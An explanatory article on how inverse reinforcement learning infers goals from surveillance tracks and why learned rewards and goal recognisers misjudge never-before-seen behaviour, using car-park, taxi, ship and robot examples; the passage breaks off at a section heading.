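# Robustness of inverse reinforcement learning to never-before-seen behaviour in surveillance data

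## What does inverse reinforcement learning learn from surveillance data?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a group of machine-learning methods for inferring what someone was trying to achieve from a record of what they did. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) recounts that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 2000 with two uses in mind: modelling how people and animals learn, and giving a machine a goal that is hard to write down by hand. Surveillance is a third use. With enough tracks from a camera, a GPS logger or a ship's transponder, an analyst can fit a model of what the tracked people seem to want, then use it to predict where they will go next, guess their destination or pick out those who don't fit. The model depends on the recordings used to train it, so problems arise with never-before-seen behaviour, which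 is any behaviour, harmless or harmful, of a kind absent from those recordings.

### States, actions and rewards

In a simple example, a fixed camera above a car park spends some months recording people who get out of their cars and walk to a shop, an office or a bus stop. An analyst lays a grid over the image. A walker's state is the square they stand in, and an action is a step to a neighbouring square or a pause. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions, such as those between car door and shop door. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function gives each state and action a score, and the analyst assumes that the walker is trying to collect the highest total. The states, actions and reward function, together with a rule for which state follows from which action, form a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical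 model of sequential decisions.

A state can describe something other than a place. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing sequential activity and travel decisions with interpretable deep inverse reinforcement learning*, modelled whole days from a Singapore travel survey. Their state holds the time, the current activity and how long it has lasted, the number of activities so far and the time since the person last left home. The actions include work, shopping and travel. They interpret the policy as a person's pattern of behaviour and the reward as the preferences behind it.

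A planner computes behaviour from a reward. Given a penalty for each square of driving lane and a smaller one for each square of pavement, it can find good routes to the shop. IRL instead infers the reward from behaviour. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) defines it as taking a decision process with the reward missing, plus a set of trajectories, and finding the reward that best explains them. To keep the search manageable, analysts often describe each state by a few features and treat the reward as a weighted sum of them. In the car park, the features might be pavement, driving lane, gap between parked cars, and arrival at the destination, which leaves four weights to learn instead of one number for every square. However, the model then cannot represent a preference for anything outside those four features.

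The recordings do not uniquely determine even four numbers. If all four are zero, every route is equally good, so any behaviour counts as optimal.

### Maximum-entropy IRL

A widely used way of choosing among the candidates comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Of all the probability distributions over trajectories that reproduce the average feature counts in the recordings, they take the one that is otherwise as random as possible. The probability of a trajectory $\tau$ then grows exponentially with its total reward $R(\tau)$:

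$$p(\tau) = \frac{\exp(R(\tau))}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau'} \exp(R(\tau'))$$

The sum $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It runs over all possible trajectories from the start state, as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) defines it, including those that nobody in the recordings ever took. (Where the destination is known, only trajectories that end there count.)

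Suppose there are only three ways to walk from a car to the shop, with total rewards of −2, −2 and −4. Their exponentials are about 0.135, 0.135 and 0.018, which sum to 0.289, so the routes have probabilities of 47%, 47% and 6%. Routes with equal reward are equally likely, and a route with one more point of reward than another is about 2.7 times as likely. Subtracting ten points from all three rewards leaves the probabilities unchanged. A trajectory's probability therefore depends on how its reward compares with those of the other routes in the sum, and a route left out of the sum has no probability.

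The full sum over paths, $Z$, is usually too large to compute directly because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length. On a grid or a road map, Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing every path by using a backward pass that adds up, for each state, the weights of all the paths that continue from it. Ratios of these sums give the action probabilities, and a forward pass from the start gives the expected number of visits to each state. For their experiments on taxi routes, they also restricted the sum to a fixed class of reasonably good paths, which saved time and excluded most routes that go in circles. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) deals with continuous motion, where the full sum is intractable, and approximates $Z$ from a limited number of feasible trajectories. Both shortcuts are sensible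 for ordinary driving but riskier in surveillance, where going in circles is one of the things an operator might want to notice.

Fitting the model means choosing the weights $\theta$ that make the recordings as probable as possible. For a weighted-sum reward, the log-probability of a trajectory with feature counts $f(\tau)$ is $\theta^\top f(\tau) - \log Z$. The slope of the first term is just $f(\tau)$, and the slope of $\log Z$ is the average feature count over the trajectories that the model itself would produce. The gradient of the average log-probability is therefore

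$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}[f(\tau)]$$

or observed feature counts minus expected ones. If recorded walkers cross two squares of driving lane per trip on average and the model's simulated walkers cross five, the gradient for that feature is −3. The weight on driving lane goes down, the simulated walkers keep off the lane a bit more, and the procedure repeats until the two averages agree. In a companion paper on the same taxi data, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, give the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and 12 bridges in a month. The fitted model should do the same, in expectation, over the same trips. Matching alone would allow an absurd model that avoids interstates on every trip but one and then drives round and round on one for 136 miles. The entropy rule excludes this by spreading the miles over many trips.

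With a weighted-sum reward, the recorded routes affect the weights only through those averages. One walker in a thousand who did something odd barely changes the averages, so even behaviour that the camera recorded can have almost no effect on the reward.

The simple 2008 version of the formula suits settings where each action has a certain outcome. Rawat and Rust explain that when outcomes also depend on chance, this version mixes the randomness of the world with the randomness of the choices, which makes the modelled agent too risk-seeking. Ziebart and colleagues corrected this in 2010 with maximum causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the choices. The simple version is enough for the car park, because a pedestrian on a grid ends up where they step. A small boat in a strong current may not end up where it is steered, so it needs the 2010 version.

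Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir proposed in 2007, assigns a prior probability to each candidate reward function and updates it according to how well that function explains the recorded actions. The result is a probability distribution over reward functions, which shows how much uncertainty remains about the reward function given the recordings.

### From sensor readings to trajectories

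Sensor data has to be turned into trajectories before it can be used. Video has to be converted into tracks of people on a grid, and GPS gives only scattered points. In Ziebart and colleagues' study, GPS loggers recorded the positions of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers every 6 to 10 seconds, over a total of more than 100,000 miles. The researchers fitted the points to a map of more than 300,000 road segments and split them into about 13,000 trips wherever a taxi stood still for long enough. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too noisy or too cyclic. Driving data sets such as NGSIM contain the tracks of cars in real traffic, and Arora and Doshi describe using them to learn how drivers weigh speed against safety when they merge onto a freeway.

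Ships broadcast their positions through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) turned nine seasons of these reports from the Canadian Arctic into 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers. They divided the sea into hexagonal cells about 6.9 km wide and gave each ship seven actions: stay put, or move to one of six neighbouring cells. They merged repeated reports from the same cell, dropped voyages with fewer than five moves, and modelled direction but not speed.

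These choices are reasonable for studying routes, but each one limits what the model can identify as unusual. The Arctic ships differed most clearly in speed, while the shapes of their routes hardly varied by ship. A vessel that moves slowly along a normal shipping lane, or stays in one cell for a day, can leave the same trajectory as one that sails straight through. The taxi study's filter for cyclic trips similarly hides a driver who keeps circling a block. Applying such cleaning steps to surveillance data would remove some of the behaviour of interest before any learning begins.

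### Forecasts, destinations and alarms

Forecasts follow directly from the formula. For example, the probability of a left turn is the sum of the probabilities of all the trajectories that begin with one. Researchers have used the same principle to forecast the paths of pedestrians in video.

Goal recognition uses Bayes' rule to reverse the forecast, inferring a destination from the path so far. For each possible destination, the model gives the probability that someone going there would have taken that path. Multiplying this by how often people go there, then rescaling the results to sum to one, gives the probability of each destination. Ziebart and colleagues show a taxi heading west with five candidate destinations. A driver going to any of the three in the east would be unlikely to start westward, so nearly all the probability goes to the other two, split mainly according to how popular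 each is. The companion paper tested the model on 1,881 withheld trips without giving it a short list of destinations. Its estimate of the destination was off by 6.7 km on average after a tenth of the trip and by 3.3 km after nine tenths.

To detect anomalies, the analyst scores a new track with the learned reward and raises an alarm when the score is too low. Oh and Iyengar (2019) reason in *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the preferences learned so far do not explain a track with such a low score.

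A much simpler way to forecast is to count what people did before at a junction and predict the most common choice. Ziebart and colleagues compared the two methods on 55,725 decisions at junctions. The best counting model predicted 86.2% correctly, while IRL predicted 91.0%, or 93.2% once it had the time of day and traffic reports. The gap was wider for whole routes, where the counting model's prediction overlapped with 62.5% of the distance driven and the IRL model's with 82.6%. Assuming that drivers take the fastest route gave an overlap of 72.5%.

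Counting does badly because it runs out of examples. When a counting model also used the destination, its accuracy fell from 85.8% with the whole map as one cell to 59.3% with four million cells, although a more precise destination should have helped. Hardly any earlier trip had passed the same junction on the way to the same small cell. IRL instead pools evidence across trips. It learns a weight for rush-hour highways from every rush-hour highway trip in the data, and can use that weight to score a road that none of the recorded drivers took. The test trips were new journeys, but they came from the same 25 drivers in the same city as the training trips, and nobody had selected them as new kinds of behaviour.

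Counting is also a weak baseline by now. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues compared several IRL models with neural networks that read the voyage so far and predict the next move, testing them on ships that were absent from training. The typical probability that each model gave to the ship's actual move, converted from log-likelihoods, was about 17% for maximum-entropy IRL with a weighted-sum reward, 28% for the best IRL variant and 44% for the best sequence network. Picking at random among the available moves gives 15%. If next-step accuracy were all that mattered, there would be little reason to use IRL on these data.

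The main argument for inverse reinforcement learning is that it learns a reward, which can be used to plan a new route when, for example, ice closes a channel. A sequence network learns only a policy, so it has no explicit objective to plan from. Arora and Doshi argue more generally that a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward often carries over or needs only an extension to the new states. The method also works at scale. Google Maps fitted a route-preference model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports a 16–24% improvement in route quality. But that system recommends routes to people who ask for them, a task that tolerates more error than judging people who did not ask to be assessed.

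### Four kinds of novelty and two kinds of error

In machine learning, distribution shift means any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The term is too broad to help much here because it covers at least four situations that make different parts of the model fail.

The surroundings can change, for example when a fence goes up across the path to the bus stop or the operator installs the model at a different car park. People still want the same things, and only the squares on the map and the possible steps between them are different. IRL ought to do best in this situation, since the analyst can keep the reward and plan again on the new map.

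Visitors can have new goals, such as reaching a parcel locker installed in a previously empty corner or, for a thief, looking into cars. The reward has no weight for either goal, and neither destination is among the three listed, so planning again with the old reward doesn't help.

Someone can also pursue a known goal in an unusual way, or make a mistake. An employee walking to the office might take a longer route to finish a phone call, or forget which door is open at weekends. The learned reward may still be correct in this case, but the error lies in the behavioural model, which is the assumed link between a person's reward and their actions. In maximum-entropy IRL, this model makes the probability of a detour fall exponentially with the reward it loses. Researchers have built models of uncertain and error-prone people, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out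 that this earlier work assumes a policy that stays fixed over time, which is not true of a new employee who goes the wrong way on Monday but walks straight to the door by Friday.

Finally, normal behaviour can drift. Over a year, more staff start coming by bus, and a short cut through the hedge becomes a path. No single day looks strange, but the recordings gradually stop matching how people use the place. Some drift is easy to handle because the analyst can measure its cause. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues included monthly ice conditions in the description of each state, so one shared reward can cover both open water and heavy ice. This approach can't account for changes that nobody thought to measure.

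A track does not show why a person moved as they did. Someone who walks slowly along a row of cars, stops beside several of them and turns back may have lost their car, or may be a warden on the first day of a new contract, or a thief. On a grid of squares, all three can leave the same trajectory, and the model then has to give them the same score.

The model can therefore make two opposite errors. It can treat new behaviour as familiar, for example by classifying the thief's walk as a roundabout trip to the bus stop, so that nobody looks closer. It can also treat harmless new behaviour as suspicious, for example by setting off an alarm for the first customer at the parcel locker. Moving the alarm threshold reduces one error but increases the other, and it can't separate behaviours that have the same score. Oh and Iyengar, who note that false alarms are typically costly in practice, want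 a measure of the model's confidence alongside the score, so that a person can check the cases where confidence is low.

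## Why can a reward that fits the recorded behaviour be wrong about new behaviour?

Many different reward functions can reproduce the car-park recordings perfectly. Some of them give very different forecasts once the site changes or somebody does something new. More of the same recordings can't show which forecast is right, because all of these reward functions would fit them equally well.

### The feasible reward set

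The feasible reward set contains all the reward functions that explain the recorded behaviour equally well. Which rewards belong to it depends on the assumed model of behaviour, because a reward that explains a walker who always takes the best route may not explain one who takes it four times out of five. If the analyst assumes the wrong model, the set may not contain the true reward. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) considers three common models: perfect optimality, maximum causal entropy, and a version from Bayesian IRL in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its long-run value. Under each model, infinitely many rewards fit the walkers' policy even if the analyst knows it exactly, so more footage alone cannot identify the true reward.

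For perfect optimality the set has a compact definition, which Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, write in terms of occupancy. The occupancy $d$ of a policy is the share of time that it spends on each pair of state and action, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying occupancy by reward and adding up gives the policy's score, so a reward $r$ is feasible when no achievable occupancy scores higher than the recorded one, $d_E$:

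$$r^\top d_E \ge r^\top d \quad \text{for every achievable } d$$

Each alternative way of behaving adds one inequality. A reward that is the same everywhere, such as the all-zero one, satisfies all of them.

The inequalities also only weakly limit the reward in places where nobody went. Suppose walkers never enter an empty corner of the car park because it lies out of their way. A reward of either −1 or −1,000 for each visit would fit this behaviour. If building work later makes that corner the only short way to the bus stop, the reward of −1 predicts that people will cut through it, while −1,000 predicts a detour.

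Maximum-entropy IRL uses more of the information in the recordings because it is fitted to how often people take each option, not just which option is best, but the ambiguity remains. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that a reward always fits if each action's reward is set to the logarithm of its recorded probability. At a square where 80% of walkers go north and 20% go east, the two rewards are −0.22 and −1.61. Their exponentials are 0.8 and 0.2, which add up to one. The model's value for a square is the logarithm of that sum, which is zero, so every square has the same future value and the model returns exactly the recorded frequencies. This reward is just the policy on a logarithmic scale and contains nothing about shops or buses. The construction works for any policy that gives every action some probability, so a perfect fit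 from such a flexible reward is no evidence that the walkers were maximising anything.

The other rewards that fit come from adding what researchers call a potential, an arbitrary score $c(s)$ for each state:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + c(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[c(s')]$$

$s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. A walker loses the potential on entering a square and regains it on leaving, so nearly all the potential terms cancel over a whole route.

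For example, suppose a walker can get from a parked car to the shop by a ramp or by some steps. Each route takes two moves with a reward of −1 per move, so both total −2 and walkers split evenly. Giving the ramp a potential of 3, with no discounting, changes the reward for moving onto it to −4 and the reward for moving off it to +2. The ramp route still totals −2 and the split stays even, so nobody can tell the two rewards apart from recordings of this car park. Then the shop opens a side door, and the move that used to lead onto the ramp leads straight inside. Under the original reward, the side door route totals −1 and the steps total −2, so walkers choose the side door with a probability of 73%. The altered reward still assigns −4 to that move, which lowers the probability to 12%.

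*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that all the rewards in this family give the same difference in value between any two policies, provided that the transitions and the discount factor don't change. An analyst can therefore use any of them to rank ways of walking through the original car park. But the proof assumes that every action has nonzero probability in the recorded policy, and an analyst can estimate that probability only for actions that appear in the recordings.

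Further recordings shrink the set of rewards that fit the data only if they contain different behaviour. Kim and colleagues prove that the set becomes strictly smaller after adding the behaviour of a new person who is at most slightly suboptimal and spends enough time on state-action pairs that nobody had visited before. Another thousand walks from the same cars to the same shop would mostly sharpen the estimate of a policy that the analyst already knows.

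*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) shows that how precisely an observer can infer a person's reward depends on who chooses the tasks. An observer who chooses them can add a known bonus to a state, watch whether the person goes there, and adjust the bonus by binary search. The number of demonstrations needed then grows only with the logarithm of the desired precision. This guarantee doesn't hold when someone else chooses the tasks, and if the same task repeats, the original ambiguity about the reward remains. Surveillance camera operators usually don't choose the tasks, because they can rarely change the scene, for example by moving fences, to see how people react.

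### A gap in the fence

Many systems narrow the set of rewards that fit the recordings by allowing only weighted sums of a few features. This can make the fitted weights unique, but that uniqueness comes partly from the restriction, not just from the recordings. If the training scenes lack a feature, its weight is not unique.

Suppose the operator installs the model at a new site where a fence runs between the cars and the shop. Route A goes around the fence and takes 10 steps. Route B goes through a gap in it and takes 6. Each step costs 1, and the gap has a weight $w$ that stands for whatever people feel about climbing through gaps in fences. The total rewards are −10 for route A and $-6+w$ for route B, so the maximum-entropy formula gives

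$$P(B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(4+w))}$$

With $w=0$ the probability of using the gap is 0.98. With $w=-4$ it is 0.50, and with $w=-8$ it is 0.02.

If no training scene had a gap, neither the recorded walkers nor the model's simulated walkers passed through one. The observed and expected counts are therefore both zero, so the gradient is zero whatever the value of $w$, and all three values fit the training data equally well.

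The software still has to use some weight. Gradient-based fitting leaves the weight where it started, which is often zero, and a penalty that favours small weights also sets it to zero. In this model, a zero weight amounts to assuming that people have no aversion to climbing through a gap in a fence. An alarm that responds to improbable routes would then ignore people who climb through the fence and go off for those who walk around it, because under the model only 2% of people would walk around. With $w=-8$ the alarm would do the reverse. Validating both models on the original site would give identical results.

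A Bayesian model that starts with equal probability on $w=0$, $w=-4$ and $w=-8$ still has equal probability on all three after training. Its forecast for the gap is the average of their three forecasts, 0.50. A model with all its probability on $w=-4$ would also forecast 0.50, so the forecast alone doesn't show how uncertain the model is about $w$.

The result is different if the gap was there during training and every recorded walker took the other route. The observed count is still zero, but the simulated walkers now use the gap 98% of the time when $w=0$, so the gradient is −0.98 and the weight falls. The gradient is −0.50 at $w=-4$ and −0.02 at $w=-8$, so the weight falls more and more slowly until the procedure stops or a penalty on large weights holds it. If one recorded walker in fifty uses the gap, the weight settles at about −7.9.

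However, an unused feature is informative only where using it would otherwise have been attractive. If the only recorded gap lay on a 20-step route, the model would give that route a probability of about 0.005% even at $w=0$. Nobody had a reason to use the gap and nobody did, so the gradient is again close to zero. An analyst who checks only that the feature occurs in the training data would be falsely reassured.

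Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, ran the same kind of test with mud instead of a gap. A person drove a simulated ground robot by remote control through a part of a village that had no mud, staying almost entirely on asphalt and avoiding grass. Maximum-entropy IRL learned weights of 0.567 for asphalt, −0.304 for grass and 0.000 for mud. The learned reward therefore ranks mud above grass, but only because the driver encountered grass to avoid and never encountered mud.

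The researchers then had the robot plan its own routes in three areas that did contain mud, with five runs in each. Using the maximum-entropy reward, it spent on average 31%, 17% and 90% of its time in the mud. In the area where it spent 17%, its route was 267 units long, while the two versions of the researchers' more cautious method took routes of over 430 units and avoided the mud entirely. A planner should choose the shorter route if mud really is better than grass. The planner worked correctly and the reward fitted the demonstrations, but the value it gave to mud was wrong, and the demonstrations contained no information about that value.

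Their cautious method estimates how uncertain each weight is and penalises terrain whose weight is too uncertain. Starting with no preference between terrains, it put the uncertainty at 0.981 for mud and 0.974 for grass, where 1 means complete ignorance. The two figures are very close, even though the driver deliberately avoided grass and never came across mud. Even a method designed to account for absent features can therefore have difficulty distinguishing them from avoided ones.

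The robot was following its own plan, not forecasting a person's, and the simulator labelled the terrain perfectly. A surveillance system would first have to recognise that the brown patch in the image is mud. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) includes this harder case in a small grid world called Lavaland, where a designer writes a reward for a training world without lava and the robot then meets lava in the test world. In two of the four variations, the designer has no lava feature at all. In the fence example, the formula would then have no $w$ at all, rather than a $w$ of unknown value, and would score a route through the gap the same as any other 6-step walk.

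A feature can also be present but mislabelled. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* gives an example from Nottingham, where the map data wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes, and drivers used the road anyway. The largest version of the model has a separate adjustment for every road segment, and it fitted the trips by giving the gated segment a large positive reward to offset the penalty for private roads. This works well for recommending routes in Nottingham, but the added reward compensates for an error in the map. If somebody corrected the label without refitting the model, the segment's reward would be too high. An adjustment learned for one segment also doesn't apply to newly opened roads.

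The same study fitted separate rewards to different regions and tested each one in other regions, where performance dropped. Part of what a model learns from a region's traffic applies only to that region, and the model's accuracy there doesn't show how large that part is.

### Neural-network rewards on unfamiliar inputs

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, an analyst can list the features that never varied in training and see which weights are untested. A neural-network reward is harder to inspect because the network calculates it from all the inputs through shared parameters, so each adjustment made for a familiar scene also changes the output for unfamiliar ones. The network may correctly score a new kind of footpath because it resembles old ones, but it can also produce meaningless scores. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), who present *GIFT*, a method for matching new objects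 to familiar ones, warn that a reward trained on packing a paintbrush may assign arbitrary values to modelling clay, even if both are for the same art class.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CLARE*, call this problem reward extrapolation error: the learned reward fails to explain the task correctly in situations the demonstrations don't cover, and misguides any agent that follows it. They attribute it to a combination of causes: the demonstrations cover only some of the states, the network is flexible enough to output almost any values between and beyond them, there are no true reward values to expose a mistake, and many different rewards explain the same behaviour. All of these apply in surveillance. The recordings contain positions and movements but no reward values, so an analyst can't calculate the error of the learned reward even on the training data, only the error of the behaviour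 it predicts.

Azad, Padar and colleagues (2025), in *SR-Reward*, trained a network to produce a reward that is meant to be high for states and actions that expert demonstrators visit often and low elsewhere. To test it on unfamiliar input, they added random noise to expert trajectories from a simulated robot hand that moves an object, and calculated the total reward. Without added safeguards, the noisy trajectories scored about as high as the originals, and even substantial noise lowered the total only modestly. The network had learned to give expert behaviour a high reward, but not to give other behaviour a lower one.

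When Azad and colleagues also trained the network on slightly perturbed copies of the demonstrations, with lower target rewards for larger perturbations, the total reward fell steeply as the noise increased. But this works mainly near the demonstrations, and they note that it does not prevent overestimation for states and actions very different from the expert's. This limit matters for surveillance because a track that resembles nothing in the recordings may be the one an operator most wants to know about.

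Planning makes overestimates on unfamiliar input matter more than underestimates. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) explains why this happens in reinforcement learning from fixed recordings. The algorithm values a state by taking the highest estimate among the available actions, and for actions missing from the recordings, the estimate is an extrapolation. Taking the maximum tends to select an estimate that is too high. If ten routes are equally good and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of one point, the highest estimate is about 1.5 points too high on average. The algorithm then uses this figure to calculate the values of earlier states, so those become too high as well. Because the algorithm only has recordings, it can't correct the overestimate by trying the action and observing the result, as an agent acting in the world could.

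Maximum-entropy IRL spreads probability over all routes instead of choosing the best one, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. An error of +3 in a route's total reward multiplies its weight in the sum $Z$ by about 20, while an error of −3 divides it by about 20. If both errors are equally likely, the weight is on average about ten times too large. Random errors in the rewards of unfamiliar routes therefore tend to lower the probability of familiar ones.

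Training corrects some of these mistakes. If an overestimated reward leads simulated walkers into a corner where no recorded walker goes, the expected count there exceeds the observed count and the gradient lowers the reward. This correction covers the routes on the training map, but if the analyst approximates $Z$ from a sample of routes, it directly covers only those in the sample. It can't fix the reward for a street in the next town or a type of vehicle that the camera first records after training. CLARE and several related methods add penalties on unfamiliar states to compensate for this gap.

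### Why policies fail separately

Having the correct reward would not repair a policy learned by imitation. Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation, trains a system to reproduce the recorded action in each recorded state. It uses no reward and no model of where actions lead, so the system cannot plan. For a square that nobody visited, any set of action probabilities fits the recordings equally well, just as any value of $w$ did for the missing gap, so a cloned policy can only extrapolate from other squares.

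Mistakes also accumulate when such a policy runs on its own. Azad and colleagues describe how a small error puts the policy in a state slightly unlike the recorded ones, where its predictions are less accurate, which leads to a larger error. Suppose a cloned policy chooses correctly at 99% of the steps along a recorded route, and never returns to the route after its first mistake. It spends about 11 steps off the route on average in a 50-step walk and about 37 in a 100-step walk, so doubling the length more than triples the time off the route. A policy that could always recover in one step would spend an average of only half a step off the route in the shorter walk and one step in the longer. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* cites the general result that the loss from behavioural cloning can grow with the square of the number of steps.

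A known remedy is DAgger, a training procedure that runs the policy, collects the states it reaches, and asks the expert what to do in them. This is feasible when the expert is a cooperative test driver, but not with surveillance data, because nobody can ask the people in a car-park recording what they would have done in those states.

These numbers overstate how serious compounding errors are for surveillance, at least where the sensor keeps working. A tracker can restart its forecast from the person's real position with every new frame, which stops errors from building up. Errors can still build up in long forecasts, such as an estimate of where a ship will be after a day without a signal. Restarting also doesn't help when the person has gone somewhere unfamiliar, because the probabilities for even the next step are then guesswork.

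Duan, He and colleagues (2025), in *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models*, tested a mild kind of novelty, in which familiar objects appear in new combinations. In a simulated roundabout, a car must navigate among four other vehicles. During training, these were either all cars or all bicycles, with equal probability. In the test, they were a mixture. Cars and bicycles differ in size, top speed and acceleration, so the mixed traffic behaves differently from either kind of training traffic. The models' input included each vehicle's type, so the change was detectable from the input.

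Duan and colleagues examined the value estimates of conservative Q-learning, a widely used method for learning from recordings. A value estimate is a prediction of the total future reward from a given situation. The estimates for the unseen mixtures of cars and bicycles were similar to those for familiar traffic, which the researchers interpret as a sign of memorisation. It would therefore have been hard to detect unfamiliar situations from these estimates. The researchers argue that more data of the same kind would not solve this, because recordings of driving among only cars or only bicycles never contain a mixture.

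The experiment used reinforcement learning with a known reward, so it shows how value estimates can fail but does not directly test rewards inferred by IRL. A system that first infers a reward and then learns values from it could get both the reward and the values wrong. The experiment was also run in simulation, as was a second test in the video game StarCraft. In that test, a standard method trained on teams of a single unit type performed 33% worse on mixed teams in three-a-side games and 55% worse in five-a-side games.

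Imitation did better than the value-based methods in this study, which complicates the case against it. The model that performed best in mixed traffic was a diffusion model, a type of network that generates a plan by gradually removing noise. The researchers trained it to imitate successful drives and gave it the types of vehicle present. It had almost half the number of crashes. A plain cloned policy trained for comparison did not match it, so the weakness of cloning depends partly on the network and on how it receives information about the scene. Even the diffusion model had difficulty with types of object that were missing from its training.

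## Why does a model read an unfamiliar goal as a familiar one?

Suppose the operator of the car park puts a bicycle rack in a far corner, and a visitor walks towards it. The analyst built the goal-recognition model before the rack existed, so its only destinations are the shop, the office and the bus stop. None of them explains the walk well, but the formula still has to divide a probability of 100% among them, and it can give almost all of it to one.

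### Five moves towards a bicycle rack

The camera records five moves. For somebody heading to the shop, each of these moves has a probability of 0.05. For the office the figure is 0.02, and for the bus stop 0.01. Multiplying over the five moves gives the probability of the whole track under each goal:

$$0.05^5 \approx 3.1\times10^{-7}, \qquad 0.02^5 = 3.2\times10^{-9}, \qquad 0.01^5 = 10^{-10}$$

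If all three destinations were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule divides each destination's likelihood by the sum of the three. The model therefore assigns a 98.96% probability to the cyclist going to the shop, 1.01% to the office and 0.03% to the bus stop.

A person who wanders at random steps to each of the four neighbouring squares with a probability of 0.25. This person would produce the same track with a probability of about 0.00098, roughly 3,000 times as high as for someone heading to the shop. Random wandering explains the track far better than any of the three destinations, but the model leaves it out of the sum because it isn't on the list of possible goals.

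*Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) gives a formula for goal recognition that rescales the probabilities to add up to one. This rescaling discards how well the goals fit in absolute terms. An ordinary shopper whose moves have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 under the three goals also comes out at 98.96% for the shop, even though the shopper's track is 100,000 times as probable under that goal as the cyclist's track is. An operator who sees only the final percentages can't tell the two people apart.

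Watching for longer makes the problem worse. After ten such moves, the model gives the shop a probability of 99.99%, even though the track is almost ten million times more likely under random wandering than under a trip to the shop. Adjusting the starting probabilities doesn't help either. The office would need about 98 times the shop's starting probability just to be equally probable after five moves, and the cyclist isn't going to the office.

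The three destinations are the model's hypothesis space, the set of goals or reward functions it can consider. The space is closed, because nothing in the data can add a fourth. Current systems often make the same assumption explicitly. *WoRD* (Anschel and Keren, 2026) infers the goals of pedestrians at intersections and vehicles at roundabouts by generating plausible routes to each candidate goal and comparing them with the track so far. It assumes that the observer knows a finite list of candidate goals and that the pedestrian or vehicle is heading for one of them. This is reasonable at a roundabout, where a vehicle has only a few ways to leave, but less so in a car park, where people can stop anywhere.

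Anschel and Keren designed their method to avoid premature certainty while a path still fits several exits. The cyclist's path poses a different problem because it fits none of the candidates. Their network takes a goal's coordinates as input, so an analyst can add the bicycle rack without retraining, but only if they know about it. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) considers settings with very many or even infinitely many possible goals, where a complete list is impractical.

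Learning a reward instead of choosing from a list gives a larger hypothesis space, but the space is still closed because the car-park reward can't represent a preference for anything outside its four features. If the analyst refits the model after many cyclists have used the rack, without adding it as a destination, the software has to fit their trips using the existing features. If the route to the rack runs between parked cars, the software may raise the weight for gaps. The fitted model would then describe people who like walking between cars, which is also how a thief behaves.

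### How people choose

The probabilities of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01 come from the behavioural model. If the analyst had assumed perfect optimality, a single step off the best routes would have had zero probability under every goal, and Bayes' rule would have required dividing zero by zero. Noisy optimality avoids this by giving worse actions a lower but nonzero probability. But it can also explain almost any track as a series of mistakes, so the model classifies the cyclist as a shopper who made five mistakes in a row.

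Real mistakes are often systematic. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) points out that much work on goal inference assumes optimal behaviour, and so works poorly for people who plan only part of the way, turn back or fail. An employee who goes to the weekday entrance every Saturday makes the same mistake each time, and a model that assumes noisy optimality would infer that the employee prefers that entrance.

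Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much such systematic errors matter. They inferred rewards from the behaviour of simulated people with various biases, such as short-sightedness or an exaggerated sense of control over chance events. They used simulations because nobody can observe a real person's reward to check the answer. When the inference treated biased people as rational apart from random mistakes, the result could be worse than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the starting probabilities.

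In one example, there is a small reward nearby and another further away. A short-sighted person walks to the near one because the far one is beyond their planning horizon. An observer who assumes the person acts optimally apart from random errors concludes that the far reward can't be much better, although the person never considered it.

Chan and colleagues also found that a model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength often still did better than one that assumed noisy optimality. Biased behaviour can reveal more about a person's preferences than rational behaviour if the observer models the bias correctly. In a simulated merging task with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever their preferences, so the inference gave the true reward a typical probability of 25% (converted from its log loss), no better than guessing. For drivers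 who planned only three steps ahead, the figure was 50%, because those who cared most about speed left the road to overtake. To benefit from this in a car park, an analyst would need to know which bias each visitor has.

### Which options they had

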